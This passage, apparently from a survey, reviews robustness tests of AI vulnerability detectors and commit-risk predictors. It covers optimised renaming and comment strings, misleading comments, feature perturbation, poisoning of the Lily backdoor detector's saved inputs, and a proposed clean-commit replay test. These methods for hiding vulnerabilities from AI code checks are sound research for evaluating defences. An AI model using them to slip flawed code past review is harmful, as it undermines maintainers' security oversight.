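If the risk score depends on the text of the code, an attacker could rewrite the vulnerable function instead of submitting clean commits beforehand. Most robustness tests of vulnerability predictors measure this kind of attack, called evasion.

The usual test starts with a vulnerable function that the model flags. The tester changes the function's text but not its behaviour, and gives the new version to the same model. The vulnerability is still there, so the model should still flag it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *HogVul*, write the attacker's task as a search for the best rewritten version *c′* of the original code *c*:

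$$\max_{c'}\;P\big(M(c')=1-y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(c')=F(c)$$

The model *M* outputs 1 for vulnerable code and 0 for safe code, *y* is the correct label, and *F* is the program's behavior. For vulnerable code, the attacker searches all the versions with the same behavior for the one that the model is most confident is safe.

The models in these tests, which the researchers call detectors, take only code as input, like those in the poisoning experiments on code. Some are general language models that receive the code and a question about it, and others are smaller models trained on labelled functions. The tests involve no history features, so a predictor could pass them all even if clean commits lowered its risk scores. The tests do indicate how much an attacker could achieve without clean commits.

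### Edits that leave the behaviour alone

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, sort 19 techniques for disguising code into three classes. Layout edits change names, comments and formatting, data-flow edits change how the program stores its values, and control-flow edits change the order and form of its steps. The main kinds of edit in this and other tests are:

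| Edit | Example | Why the behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `total` becomes `v1` throughout a function | Names don't affect what a program computes |
| Comments | A comment appears, changes or disappears | The compiler discards comments |
| Inactive code | A block that the compiler skips under its current settings | It never becomes part of the program |
| Unreachable code | A branch whose condition is always false | It never runs |
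| Restructuring | A `for` loop becomes a `while` loop | Both perform the same steps |
| Data encoding | The number 8 becomes 5 + 3 | The value is the same |
| Virtualisation | The code becomes instructions for a small interpreter in the same file | The interpreter performs the original steps |

The last column describes edits that work as intended. An edit can also introduce an error, such as a new variable name that clashes with an existing one or a rewritten loop that stops one step early. If the edit has broken the code or removed the vulnerability, a model that no longer reports the vulnerability hasn't made a mistake.

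Testers can check an edit by parsing the code, compiling it or running the program's tests. Parsing checks only the grammar, while compiling also checks that the names and types fit together. Only running the tests checks behaviour, and only in the cases the tests cover. Most benchmarks consist of single functions taken out of their projects, so testers can't run them and often can't even compile them.

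In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) worked around this with a parser that tolerates missing definitions. They accepted an edit if the new version had no more syntax errors than the original, and over 99% of the edits they report on passed. They also compiled 1,434 self-contained functions. All still compiled after edits to comments, inactive code and unreachable code, but renaming broke 131 of them (9.1%) because the new names collided with names from standard header files. They counted broken functions as failed attacks. They don't claim to have proved that the edited code behaves identically, though there is little doubt that it does when the edits only affect comments or code that never runs.

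Heavy obfuscation leaves more room for doubt. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite every file. Turning a 250-line C file into an interpreter and a list of instructions is hard, and GPT-4o could easily have accidentally removed the vulnerability.

### How testers count successes

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 vulnerable functions and a model flags 70 of them, a recall of 70%. A tester tries three attacks on these 70, one at a time. Renaming makes the model miss 14, new comments make it miss 28, and unreachable code makes it miss 21. The model misses some functions under more than one attack, and it misses 42 under at least one.

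As in the CodePoisoner experiments, the attack success rate is the share of flagged functions whose prediction the attack flips, but here it includes only functions labelled vulnerable. The rate is 14/70 = 20% for renaming, 40% for comments and 30% for unreachable code. It excludes the 30 vulnerable functions that the model failed to flag before the attack, because they had no correct prediction to flip.

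Complete resistance, a measure that Sun and colleagues introduce, is the share of detected functions that survive every attack tried. Here it is (70 − 42)/70 = 40%. The loss of recall compares the 42 hidden functions with all 100, so recall falls by 42 percentage points, from 70% to 28%. The two measures are linked:

$$\text{loss of recall}=\text{recall}\times(1-\text{complete resistance})=0.7\times0.6=0.42$$

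Measuring robustness by the drop in recall can make a poor model look robust. A model that finds only 10 of 100 vulnerable functions can lose at most 10 percentage points, even if it misses all 10 after the code is rewritten.

The success rates of the separate attacks don't determine complete resistance either. Suppose a tester tries five attacks and each hides 14 of the 70 functions, a success rate of 20%. Complete resistance is 80% if all five hide the same 14 functions, but zero if no two attacks hide the same function.

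Complete resistance assumes an attacker who can find the attack that works for each function, for instance by trying all of them on a copy of the model. An attacker who has to pick one edit and submit it succeeds only as often as that edit does. Neither measure counts false alarms, so a useless model that labels every function vulnerable has 100% recall and 100% complete resistance.

### Five attacks on six models

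Sun and colleagues assembled 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions from three public datasets and asked six models to label each one vulnerable or benign. Four of the models have published weights: Llama 3.1 8B, StarCoder2 15B, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and CodeAstra, a small model fine-tuned to find vulnerabilities. The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, are available only through OpenAI's service.

All five attacks insert a short string of characters, which the team found by automated search. They place it in a variable name, a comment, an unreachable branch or one of two kinds of inactive code (an unused macro or a disabled block). For a function *x* and string *σ*, the search raises

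$$J(\sigma;x)=\log p(\text{benign}\mid x,\sigma)-\log p(\text{vulnerable}\mid x,\sigma)$$

averaged over ten sample functions. If the model gives a function a 20% chance of being benign and an 80% chance of being vulnerable, *J* is log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39, and once it rises above zero the model prefers "benign".

The team ran the search on a seventh model, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, and used the resulting strings unchanged on all six targets. This method, called a transfer attack, needs no access to the target's internals. The team also ran the search directly on Llama, CodeAstra and StarCoder2. The table gives the direct attack results for those three models and the transfer attack results for the other three.

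| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged | Complete resistance | Recall after the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 0.13% | 0.1% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 70.0% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 99.0% | not given | 9.61% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | 0.62% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 13.00% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 55.96% | 41.2% |

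For five of the six models, at most 13% of the detections survived all five attacks. Only four of CodeAstra's 3,454 detections of vulnerable functions survived the direct attacks.

CodeAstra flags harmless functions as often as vulnerable ones, so its verdicts carried no information about vulnerability even before the attacks. The attacks show that irrelevant text controls its answers, but they didn't remove any real protection. GPT-5-mini separates the two groups best, but it flags vulnerable functions only 19 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Sun and colleagues call both models questionable as the only check on new code. StarCoder2 flags 99% of the vulnerable functions, but it may flag nearly everything.

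The team also attacked harmless functions, to see whether the edits hid vulnerabilities specifically or disrupted the models' answers in general. Every harmless function that a model had classified as benign was still classified as benign after the attack. This is weak evidence, because the search had chosen strings that pushed answers towards "benign", and the models already gave that answer for these functions. Attacking the harmless functions that the models had wrongly flagged would be more informative. If the models then classified those as benign too, the string would be acting as a general signal for "benign" rather than disguising a flaw.

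A comparison with random edits is more convincing. Random text in a comment hid 13.2% of the detected functions, while optimised text hid 91.5% under the same conditions. Random renaming hid between 7% and 30%, depending on the model. Optimising the edits therefore matters a lot, but these models also change a fair number of answers after random edits.

Models differ in which attack affects them most. In the transfer test, StarCoder2 lost 86.8% of its detections to the unused macro and at most 4% to any other attack. CodeAstra lost 4.7% to renaming in the transfer test, but 85.4% when the team ran the search on CodeAstra itself. A tester who tried only transferred renaming would have concluded that both models were robust.

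### Is GPT-5-mini more robust?

GPT-5-mini did much better than the others. Single attacks succeeded between 11% and 28% of the time, and its complete resistance was 56%. There are reasons to think this figure could be too high or too low.

It may be too high because GPT-5-mini faced only transferred strings. When Sun and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-Coder 32B by renaming, names transferred from another model hid 26.9% of its detections, while names found by searching on the model itself hid 92.6%. Nobody outside OpenAI can run that search on GPT-5-mini. When they tried names from the larger Qwen model on GPT-5-mini, the success rate of renaming rose only from 10.6% to 13.4%, and they conclude that a weak source model doesn't explain the low transfer. But both source models belong to the Qwen family, so strings from a model more like GPT-5-mini might still transfer better.

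It may be too low because GPT-5-mini can give different answers about the same code. The team could switch off most of this randomness for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5-mini, which had to run at its default settings. If a model changed its answer on 5% of detected functions each time it was asked again about the unedited code, it would appear to lose 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of them over five attacks, even if the edits had no effect. Asking the same question five times about the unedited code would show how much of the 44% loss comes from this randomness.

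### A different test gives a different ranking

*SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security problems in AI tools for code, includes its own experiment. The researchers applied the same six attacks, all from earlier work, to six large language models and to UniXcoder, a smaller model that they trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another.

Attacks that rename things or fake a safety check misled all seven models. The other attacks mostly failed or had mixed effects, and one made Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to label code vulnerable. Before the attacks, UniXcoder had an F1-score of about 0.85 and the language models scored between 0.61 and 0.66, though UniXcoder had been trained on the same kind of data. Wu and colleagues found little relation between a model's accuracy on unedited code and its robustness.

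GPT-4o was the most robust model tested, with an average change in accuracy of about 4.4%, compared with about 19.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet in the tests of Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o lost 87% of its detections. Both results can be right, because the 4.4% is an average over edits that were not optimised against a language model, while the 87% counts every function that at least one of five optimised attacks could hide. Wu and colleagues also attribute GPT-4o's good result largely to its poor accuracy on one attack's functions before the edit, which left less room for a drop.

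One can't conclude from the ranking that GPT-4o is a robust model, only that these six edits didn't change its accuracy much.

### Rewriting can also expose a bug

An attack success rate counts the bugs that a model stops finding, but not those it starts finding. Li and colleagues counted both in their obfuscation tests. They tested 15 language models on 565 vulnerable files in C, C++, Python and Solidity (a language for blockchain contracts), using 12 kinds of rewriting. A model succeeded only if its report included the right type of vulnerability.

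In 10.7% of the comparisons between original and rewritten Solidity contracts, the model succeeded on the original and failed on the rewritten version, and in 8.1% it did the reverse. The average success rate of the 15 models on the original contracts was about 58%, so they lost about 18% of the vulnerabilities they had found and gained about 19% of those they had missed. Rewriting these contracts mostly changed which vulnerabilities the models found and had little effect on how many.

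The usual test would count the 18% as the attack success rate. Some of it may be ordinary instability, since an uncertain prediction can flip in either direction after any edit. That doesn't help the defender much, because an attacker can keep the versions that hide the bug and discard the rest. But a tester who reports only lost detections can't tell whether the edits disguise the bug or the predictions are just unstable.

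Virtualisation, by contrast, had a success rate of about 80% on C and C++. DeepSeek-R1, for example, named the right vulnerability in 29% of the original C files and in 5% of the virtualised ones. Mixing programming languages came second, at around 75%. GPT-4o was also most likely to make mistakes in these two kinds of rewrite, so some of the drop in detection may have occurred because the rewritten code no longer contained the vulnerability. A maintainer would also be unlikely to accept a patch that adds an interpreter to a media parser for no apparent reason.

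The effect of obfuscation also depends on how answers are scored. When Li and colleagues counted any report of a vulnerability as a success, obfuscation rarely lowered the score and often raised it. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 39% to 80% on the C files after renaming. But every file in the test was vulnerable, so a model that flagged strange-looking code more often would score higher whether or not it had identified the bug. Renaming lowered scores in the tests of Sun and colleagues, who also asked only whether the code was vulnerable. This is probably because they searched for names that made the model answer "benign", while Li and colleagues used meaningless names from GPT-4o.

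It is unclear whether larger models are more robust to obfuscation. Li and colleagues report that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters lose more detections, but elsewhere they report that larger models are often less stable.

### Coding agents and newer models

Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, which combine a language model with instructions and other software for programming: GitHub Copilot running on GPT-5, and OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5-Codex. On the Solidity, C and C++ files, the agents found more vulnerabilities than the language models alone, whether or not the code was obfuscated. Obfuscation rarely made the agents miss vulnerabilities they had found in the original code, except when it used embedded assembly code in Solidity or virtualisation in C and C++.

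The agents lost few detections on the 20 files where the other 15 models had lost the most. Choosing the files this way probably makes the agents look better than they are, because the other models' losses on those files were partly bad luck, and almost any new model would seem more stable on them. The discussion calls the agents substantially more robust, but the summary says that obfuscation affected them about as much as it did the other models.

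Most of the other models are older:

| Tests | Newest models under attack |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (HogVul) | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 |
| Wu and colleagues | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout |
| Li and colleagues (obfuscation) | GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex, inside agents |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, August 2025 version |

The newest models in these tests belong to the GPT-5 generation of 2025. Both tests that include this generation suggest that newer models are harder to fool, but one used only transferred attacks and the other only a few dozen selected files. A team that uses a current model would have to run the test again, because it can't assume that the model would lose 87% of its detections, as GPT-4o did, or that it would keep 56% or more.

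### Attackers who adapt

Sun and colleagues point out that complete resistance can only fall when testers add attacks. The published figures are therefore upper limits on how much would survive a determined attacker.

Small changes to an attack can make it more effective. The main tests placed the comment at the start of the function, which removed 42% of Llama's detections. Placing it at the end removed 75%. The tests also applied the five attacks one at a time, so a prediction that stayed the same under each attack might still change when two are combined.

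HogVul, by Yang and colleagues, combines attacks in this way. It keeps several versions of the code with different variable names and moves them towards the names that have lowered the model's confidence most. When renaming stops making progress, HogVul keeps the best names found so far and switches to restructuring the code, for example by changing the form of a loop. When restructuring stops helping, it goes back to renaming. Its average attack success rate was 26.05% higher than that of earlier methods. The three models it attacked are much smaller than today's language models, so the result supports combining attacks but doesn't show how well the combination would work on current models.

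*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows the largest gap between a fixed attack and an adaptive one. It tested misleading comments on 125 vulnerable functions and four detectors. One fixed comment hid only 3% to 17% of the detected vulnerabilities, while comments tailored to each case hid 91% to 100%. Testing only the fixed comment would have made the detectors look fairly safe.

Adaptive attacks, however, need feedback from the model. HogVul queries the model many times for each function and uses the model's confidence to guide the attack. An outside contributor can do this if the project uses a public model that anyone can run. If the predictor is private and only maintainers can see its scores, the contributor has to develop the attack on another model and rely on it to transfer. Such transfer worked well against most of the models Sun and colleagues tested, but less well against the newest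 one.

### Would a reviewer notice?

Sun and colleagues concede that their strings often look unnatural, especially as variable names. A tool that enforces naming rules might reject them, and the success rates are reported on the assumption that no such tool is in use. The tests cover automated checks without human review. Maintainers who read patches would at least question a variable with a long, meaningless name.

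This objection is weaker against other attacks. Many of the replacement names that Yang and colleagues use are close in meaning to the originals, such as `copied` for `copy`. Both `for` and `while` loops are ordinary code, and the comments in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's tests are plain English. An attack that looks natural can therefore succeed, at least against the models in those two tests. None of these experiments measures how often a human reviewer would accept the edited code, so the success rates apply only to the model, not to the whole review process.

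Unlike poisoning with clean commits, evasion introduces an odd edit together with the bug, which may draw attention to the bug. Some edits, such as adding unreachable code, could also raise the risk score from a model like LAPredict because they add lines.

### Training on the attacks

The obvious response is to train the model on attacked code with the correct labels, which researchers call adversarial training. Sun and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on examples of all five attacks, then ran a new search for strings against the trained model. The attack success rates changed as follows:

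| Attack | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 43.5% | 89.6% |
| Comment | 42.0% | 0.2% |
| Unused macro | 65.5% | 16.9% |
| Disabled block | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Unreachable branch | 86.7% | 68.2% |

The model became almost immune to two attacks but about twice as vulnerable to renaming, even though its training had included renaming. The share of detected functions that survived every attack rose from 0.13% to 3.88%, or from 2 to about 48 of the 5,000 functions. Recall on unedited code fell from 31.0% to 24.7%, so the model detected about 316 fewer functions.

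A possible explanation is that the model learned to ignore comments and inactive code, which is easy because they never affect what a program does. It can't ignore variable names in the same way, because it needs them to follow the code and they often indicate its purpose.

Testing with the old strings again after training might have produced a much better result. Risse and Böhme had earlier found that models trained to withstand particular edits overfit to those edits. A robustness score after adversarial training therefore means little unless the test also includes new attacks.

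### Benchmarks made of single functions

All of these tests depend on labels, and many of the labels come from benchmarks that may not measure vulnerability detection. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection and found that 88% define the task as deciding whether a single function is vulnerable. They then examined functions from the most popular datasets and found that, for more than 90% of them, the function alone isn't enough to decide.

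One of their examples is a function in TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, that divides by the number of parts it should split its input into. It crashes if that number is zero, but whether this can happen depends on the calling code, which may check the number first. Functions labelled safe have the same problem, since many of them would be vulnerable if a different caller passed them bad values.

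Models still score well on these benchmarks. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function, without word order or code structure. It did about as well as the best published models. Word counts are therefore enough for a high score, perhaps because vulnerable functions tend to come from certain projects or deal with certain subjects.

If detectors do rely on such words, that would explain why renaming and comments have so much effect. It would also make the results harder to interpret. Suppose a model flags 70 functions labelled vulnerable, but 20 of them are mislabelled and harmless. An attack changes the model's answer on 35 of the 70, including all 20 harmless ones, where the new answer is correct. The reported attack success rate is 50%, but the attack hides only 15 of the 50 real vulnerabilities, or 30%.

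Testers have tried to reduce this problem. Sun and colleagues took 3,000 of their functions from PrimeVul, which they chose for its more careful labels, and the other 2,000 from BigVul and DiverseVul, whose labels they describe as noisy. Wu and Nita-Rotaru required every test case to build within its project and had GPT-5-mini confirm that the vulnerability was real. Such test cases are better than functions without context, but GPT-5-mini flagged 54% of harmless functions in the other test, which asked a more general question.

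The best defence of these tests is that they can reveal errors without correct labels. If two versions of a function behave the same way, they are either both vulnerable or both safe, so a model that gives them different answers must be wrong about one, even if nobody can tell which. The critique by Risse and colleagues therefore leaves the evidence of inconsistency intact, but it undermines the inference from a changed answer to a missed vulnerability.

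Consistency alone also doesn't show that a model can detect vulnerabilities. A model that classified functions only by their number of loops would give the same answer after any amount of renaming and commenting, without detecting whether the code is safe.

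## Robustness tests of models that score changes

Models that score changes take a code difference as input, often with a commit message and history features. Researchers have tested these models by distorting the code difference or the numerical features. The closest experiment to distorting the history itself involves a backdoor detector that compares new code with earlier revisions.

### Presenting a change backwards

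The rewriting tests keep a program's behaviour the same and check whether the model's answer also stays the same. In *ReDef*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead changed what an edit means and checked whether the model's performance dropped.

One example is a commit that replaces `use(p)` with `if (p) use(p)`, which stops the program from crashing when the pointer `p` is null. The reversed commit removes the check and brings the crash back. A model that scores changes by their effect should rate the reversed commit as riskier.

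The team collected changes to single functions from 22 C and C++ projects, including Linux, Chromium and FFmpeg. Because SZZ makes so many labelling errors, they instead looked for reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier commit and name it. They ran GPT-4o on each candidate three times and kept the candidate only if GPT-4o classified the original change as defective every time. This left 3,164 defective changes out of 6,257 candidates. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels by hand and confirmed 92. The defects include bugs of all kinds, not just vulnerabilities.

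The other 10,268 changes are clean. To screen them, the team read the messages of up to five later commits to the same function and discarded the change if any message mentioned, for example, a revert or a bug fix. If five harmless commits to the function come before the fix, the check misses the fix, and a defective change can stay in the clean group.

Nam and colleagues fine-tuned four language models for code and ran their four probes on two of them, CodeBERT and the much larger Qwen2.5. The table gives F1-scores averaged over ten training runs.

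| Probe | Distorted data | CodeBERT, before and after | Qwen2.5, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers for changed lines appear on random lines | Training and test | 0.352, 0.353 | 0.342, 0.333 |
| Old and new function trade places in half the cases | Test only | 0.352, 0.354 | 0.338, 0.339 |
| Added lines carry the "deleted" tag and the other way round | Test only | 0.395, 0.392 | 0.354, 0.341 |
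| Added and deleted blocks trade places in half the cases | Training and test | 0.397, 0.395 | 0.350, 0.350 |

No score fell by more than 0.013. This is a failure because the probes changed the meaning and the testers kept the old labels, so a model that relied on the meaning would have lost most of its score. The same result would be good in a rewriting test, where the meaning stays the same.

The dataset's own counts show how much. Of the clean changes, 6,524 fix a bug, so they reintroduce it when reversed. Of the defective changes, 1,795 put a bug into working code, so they remove it when reversed. A perfect model would switch its answer on all of these. It would still agree with the old label on 1,270 defective changes that were failed fixes. (The published breakdown leaves out 99 defective changes.) Its F1-score would drop from 1 to

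$$\frac{2\times1270}{2\times1270+6524+1795}\approx0.23$$

When the team distorted only the test data, a stable score meant that the trained model made little use of the direction of the change. When they distorted the training data too, a stable score meant that a model could learn the task just as well without this information.

However, the models had little performance to lose, which weakens this evidence. About 23.6% of the changes are defective, so a model that flags every change as defective gets an F1-score of 0.38. CodeBERT's best score is 0.397, and Qwen2.5 never scores above 0.354. Nam and colleagues reply that even a weak model should get clearly worse when the logic of its input is reversed.

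Precision helps to settle this, because flagging changes at random would give a precision of 23.6%. CodeBERT's precision was 30.8% with the tags in the right direction and 30.7% with them reversed. It kept almost all of its modest advantage over chance, so that advantage can't have come from the direction of the change. Qwen2.5's precision fell from 25.8% to 24.3%, which removed about two-thirds of an already very small advantage. The claim that the models ignore meaning is therefore well supported for CodeBERT, but the Qwen2.5 result mostly shows that the model had hardly learned the task.

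The F1-score also summarises the whole test set, whereas an attacker cares about the score of one commit. Individual risk scores could have moved a good deal in both directions without changing the F1-score much.

If a predictor ignores the direction of a change, poisoning it through retraining should be easier, though nobody has tested this. The model would treat a fix that adds a check and a later commit that removes one as almost the same change. After retraining on the fix, which is correctly labeled "clean", the model could then label the removal clean too.

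### Changing the numbers a predictor receives

Many change-level predictors take a table of numbers as input. In *Investigating Adversarial Attacks in Software Analytics via Machine Learning Explainability*, Awal, Rochan and Roy (2024) attacked seven such models, including logistic regression and random forests. These are evasion attacks because they leave the trained model unchanged.

The attack picks the most influential features, usually one to three, using explanation methods, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. It then raises or lowers each chosen feature by one standard deviation. The highest share of correct predictions that became wrong was 86.6%, for a logistic regression on commits to the PostgreSQL database, after a change to a single feature.

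This figure counts mistakes in both directions, but an attacker only wants buggy commits to pass as clean. The test set had 1,524 clean commits and 520 buggy ones, so most of the flips could have been clean commits that the model now flagged. Awal and colleagues repeated the test with equal numbers of both and got 85.9%. The accuracy and F1-score they report for that test imply that at least two-thirds of the correctly flagged buggy commits flipped to "clean".

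Whether a contributor could make these changes is another question. The paper gives standard deviations for a different dataset, of commits to mobile apps, together with one example commit:

| Feature | Example commit | One standard deviation | What a contributor could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directories changed | 1 | 14 | Spread the commit out or split it up |
| Files changed | 4 | 72 | Spread the commit out or split it up |
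| Lines added | 25 | 8,377 | Add padding, or cut down to what the bug needs |
| Lines deleted | 0 | 5,592 | Delete code the project can spare |
| Developers | 4 | 10 | Raise it by one per new account |
| Unique changes to the files | 1 | 229 | Raise it slowly with more commits |

Adding one standard deviation would turn the 25-line commit into one of 8,402 lines. Subtracting one standard deviation would give a negative value, which the attack discards, so for an ordinary commit in this dataset the attack can only make such numbers larger. In the paper's worked example, larger numbers for directories and deleted lines raised the risk score from 33% to 54%, but an attacker wants to lower it. The PostgreSQL features were normalised first, so a standard deviation may be a more reasonable step there, but the paper doesn't convert it back into lines or files.

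The number of developers was the most influential feature in the mobile data, and changing it alone reversed 49.9% of a decision tree's correct predictions. A contributor can't lower the number of developers for a given file, and would need ten accounts to raise it by ten. Twenty clean commits would add at most 20 to the number of unique changes, which is less than a tenth of that feature's standard deviation.

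The attack also changes each feature independently, which a real commit can't do. A commit that touches 72 more files also adds lines and brings in the histories of those files. Awal and colleagues say that the effect on the source code is outside their scope. In their scenario, the adversary intercepts the model's input, so the results apply most directly to someone who can edit the feature table. To measure what a contributor could achieve, a tester would have to edit real commits and recompute all their features.

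The success rate also depends on the explanation method. On the PostgreSQL data, it was between 57% and 87% with SHAP, and between 12% and 37% with PyExplainer, which was designed for change-level defect predictors. A low rate may only mean that the tester picked the wrong features.

### Commit messages

The commit message is the easiest input for a contributor to change, because it doesn't have to compile or be accurate. Some predictors, including DeepJIT and Meta's language model, use this kind of text. Neither of the tests above covers it. Nam and colleagues left messages out to make a fair comparison between ways of presenting code, and the models that Awal and colleagues attacked use only numbers.

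A test of message framing would keep the code change fixed and vary the commit message. The tester might have the model score the same vulnerable commit three times, first with a neutral description, then with a reassuring one ("refactoring, no functional change"), and then with a warning that it touches memory handling. The code is equally vulnerable each time, so a lower risk score for the reassuring version than for the neutral one is an error. The tester would also need to include harmless commits with the same three descriptions, to detect a model that flags everything.

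Wu and Nita-Rotaru's success with misleading code comments suggests that framing could have a large effect. A commit message can make the same false claims, and readers expect it to explain the change. But a model may give less weight to text outside the code, so the result may not apply to commit messages.

Commit messages also matter for poisoning because they help determine the labels. ReDef excluded about half of the reverted changes, mostly because the revert message didn't give a specific enough reason. A developer who reverts a bad commit with a vague message can therefore keep that commit out of the defective group.

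### Poisoning a record of earlier revisions

The experiment closest to a manipulated project history concerns Lily, a tool built to catch backdoors in new commits and releases (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, *Not In My Git Yard*, 2026). "Backdoor" here has its ordinary security meaning of hidden code that gives access to anyone who knows a secret input. Lily has no trained classifier and gives no risk score, but whether it flags new code depends on what it recorded from older code.

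Lily runs each new version for ten minutes with a fuzzer and records which types of system call each input causes. System calls are a program's requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program. Lily raises an alarm when an input causes a combination of calls that meets two conditions:

- None of the test inputs saved from earlier revisions causes that combination in the new version.
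- The old version doesn't produce that combination for the same input.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 programs, including PHP and SQLite. Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on backdoored commits and 83% of runs on backdoored releases. It raised a false alarm in 0.2% of runs on safe commits and 4.3% of runs on safe releases.

The saved inputs are the weak point. An attacker could first submit a commit that makes the program check for the secret input but do nothing harmful when it arrives. The fuzzer may find inputs that pass this check and save them. Later the attacker adds the malicious code behind the check. When Lily runs the saved inputs on the new version to build its baseline of normal behavior, those inputs trigger the backdoor, and the backdoor's system calls become part of the baseline. The first commit contains no backdoor, so by itself it is as clean as the commits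 in the attack on a predictor.

To simulate this, Kokkonis and colleagues put 100 inputs that trigger the backdoor into the saved set. On average, detection fell from 90% to 54% for commits and from 83% to 46% for releases. The effect varied widely between programs. Without poisoning, Lily detected every backdoored commit at least once in 20 runs. With poisoning, it missed four of the 13 in all 20 runs and still detected three every time. The attack had no effect on the file server ProFTPD, because its backdoor can cause many different combinations of calls and the 100 inputs didn't cover them all.

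The team also tested a hardened mode, which discards any saved input that causes different system calls in the old and new versions. The mode removed every poisoned input and brought detection back to 90% for commits and 84% for releases. But it also discards inputs whose behaviour changed for legitimate reasons, and false alarms rose to 2.5% for commits and 18% for releases.

This is good evidence that harmless-looking preparation could weaken a tool that relies on a project's past, but weaker evidence about how often an attacker would succeed. The team inserted the inputs directly and chose them from those that Lily had already linked to the backdoor. They call this an extreme scenario and didn't measure how many such inputs a real preparatory commit would leave behind. They also argue that failed attempts would probably expose the attacker. That is plausible for the commit with the backdoor,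 which Lily still caught about half the time, but the preparatory commit contains nothing for Lily to flag.

In its hardened mode, Lily can rerun a saved input on two versions and detect that the input's effect has changed. A vulnerability predictor has no equivalent check, because rerunning an old commit can't show why someone made it.

Ganz and colleagues trained a model that comes closer to a predictor with history features. It flags unusual contributor behaviour in Git histories, and Kokkonis and colleagues report that it detected 15 of 19 attacks with about 11% false alarms. They wanted to compare it with Lily but couldn't get the model's published code to run on a modern system. Researchers who want to poison an existing history-based model may therefore have to rebuild one first.

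### Label noise is a different problem

Some predictors are designed to cope with wrong labels in a project's history. *Learning from What We Know* (2020) presents TROVON, which predicts vulnerable components and learns in particular from past vulnerability fixes and the code around them. On three security-critical open-source systems, TROVON outperformed earlier techniques, both with clean training data and with the noisy labels of a real history.

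This does not show that the model resists poisoning. In the leaf from the earlier example, 6 of 20 training commits introduced a vulnerability, so a new commit gets a risk score of 30%. If random noise changes 5% of all the vulnerable labels in the project to "clean", the score in this leaf falls to 28.5% on average. Scores in the other leaves fall in about the same proportion, so the ranking of commits hardly changes. By contrast, adding 20 clean commits chosen to fall in this leaf halves its score to 15% and leaves the other leaves unchanged. Those 20 commits would make up only 0.2% of a training set of 10,000.

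Real label noise isn't spread evenly, since the newest vulnerabilities have had the least time to be discovered, but nobody aims it at a particular component. Methods that search for wrong labels also have nothing to correct in the chosen commits. TROVON might resist clean commits for another reason, since a model that learns from fixes may never train on ordinary harmless commits. The comparison under noisy labels doesn't test this.

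### A replay test for clean commits

None of these experiments adds harmless commits to a project's history and measures how they affect the risk score of a later vulnerability. The design proposed below would do that using only a private copy of an old repository, so it puts no live project at risk.

1. The experimenter chooses vulnerabilities whose introducing commits are known, preferably from hand-checked data. Each introducing commit is a target.
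2. A program replays the project's history in date order and retrains the predictor every month. A commit counts as vulnerability-introducing only from the day its fix merged, both in the training labels and in the history features.
3. Before the target's date, the program inserts a fixed budget of clean commits into the target's component, for example 5, 20 or 50 over six months. Each one has to compile and pass the project's tests.
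4. The program recomputes all later features, reruns the tracing on the altered history and records the target's risk score.

The experimenter has to rerun the tracing after inserting the commits because `git blame` may attribute an old bug to one of them. Marking them all as clean would guarantee the attacker clean labels, which no real contributor can count on.

The most important comparison is with the same number of ordinary commits. Extra activity changes the churn features whatever its purpose, so a plain before-and-after comparison would mix two effects. The experimenter could write one large pool of harmless commits for each component. One version of the history gets a random draw from the pool, and another gets the commits that the simulated attacker picks. With *s* for the target's risk score, the total effect splits into two parts:

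$$s_{\text{chosen}}-s_{\text{none}}=(s_{\text{ordinary}}-s_{\text{none}})+(s_{\text{chosen}}-s_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Suppose the target scores 0.40 with no added commits, 0.46 with 20 ordinary ones and 0.31 with 20 chosen by the attacker. The extra activity raised the score by 0.06, and the attacker's choice of commits lowered it by 0.15 relative to the ordinary ones. At a threshold of 0.35, the chosen commits would hide the vulnerability. If they also gave 0.46, the attacker's selection would have had no effect.

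To separate the effect of updated features from the effect of retraining, an experimenter could first freeze the model while the features update, then retrain it while the features stay frozen. A model that uses only the text of the change is a useful check, because its score shouldn't change while the model is frozen. If it does, the replay has a bug. The experimenter should also put the chosen commits into an unrelated component to test whether the effect depends on where they go.

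The simulated attacker should have only information from before the insertion date, because a selection based on later data would repeat the mistake of Yim's shuffled test. The tests should also vary how much the attacker knows about the predictor, from only that it exists to all its features. If the team adds a defence, such as a cap on how much one author's commits can improve a file's record, the attacker has to know about it and choose again, for the same reason as in the tests of adversarial training.

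The experimenter should report how much each target's risk score changes, how much its rank among that month's commits changes, and whether it crosses the threshold. The report should also include overall accuracy, since a drop might alert the team. The experimenter would also have to repeat the retraining with different random seeds, because a small drop in one target's score could easily be chance. In ReDef, the share of defects that CodeBERT found with its tagged input had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between runs that differed only in the seed.

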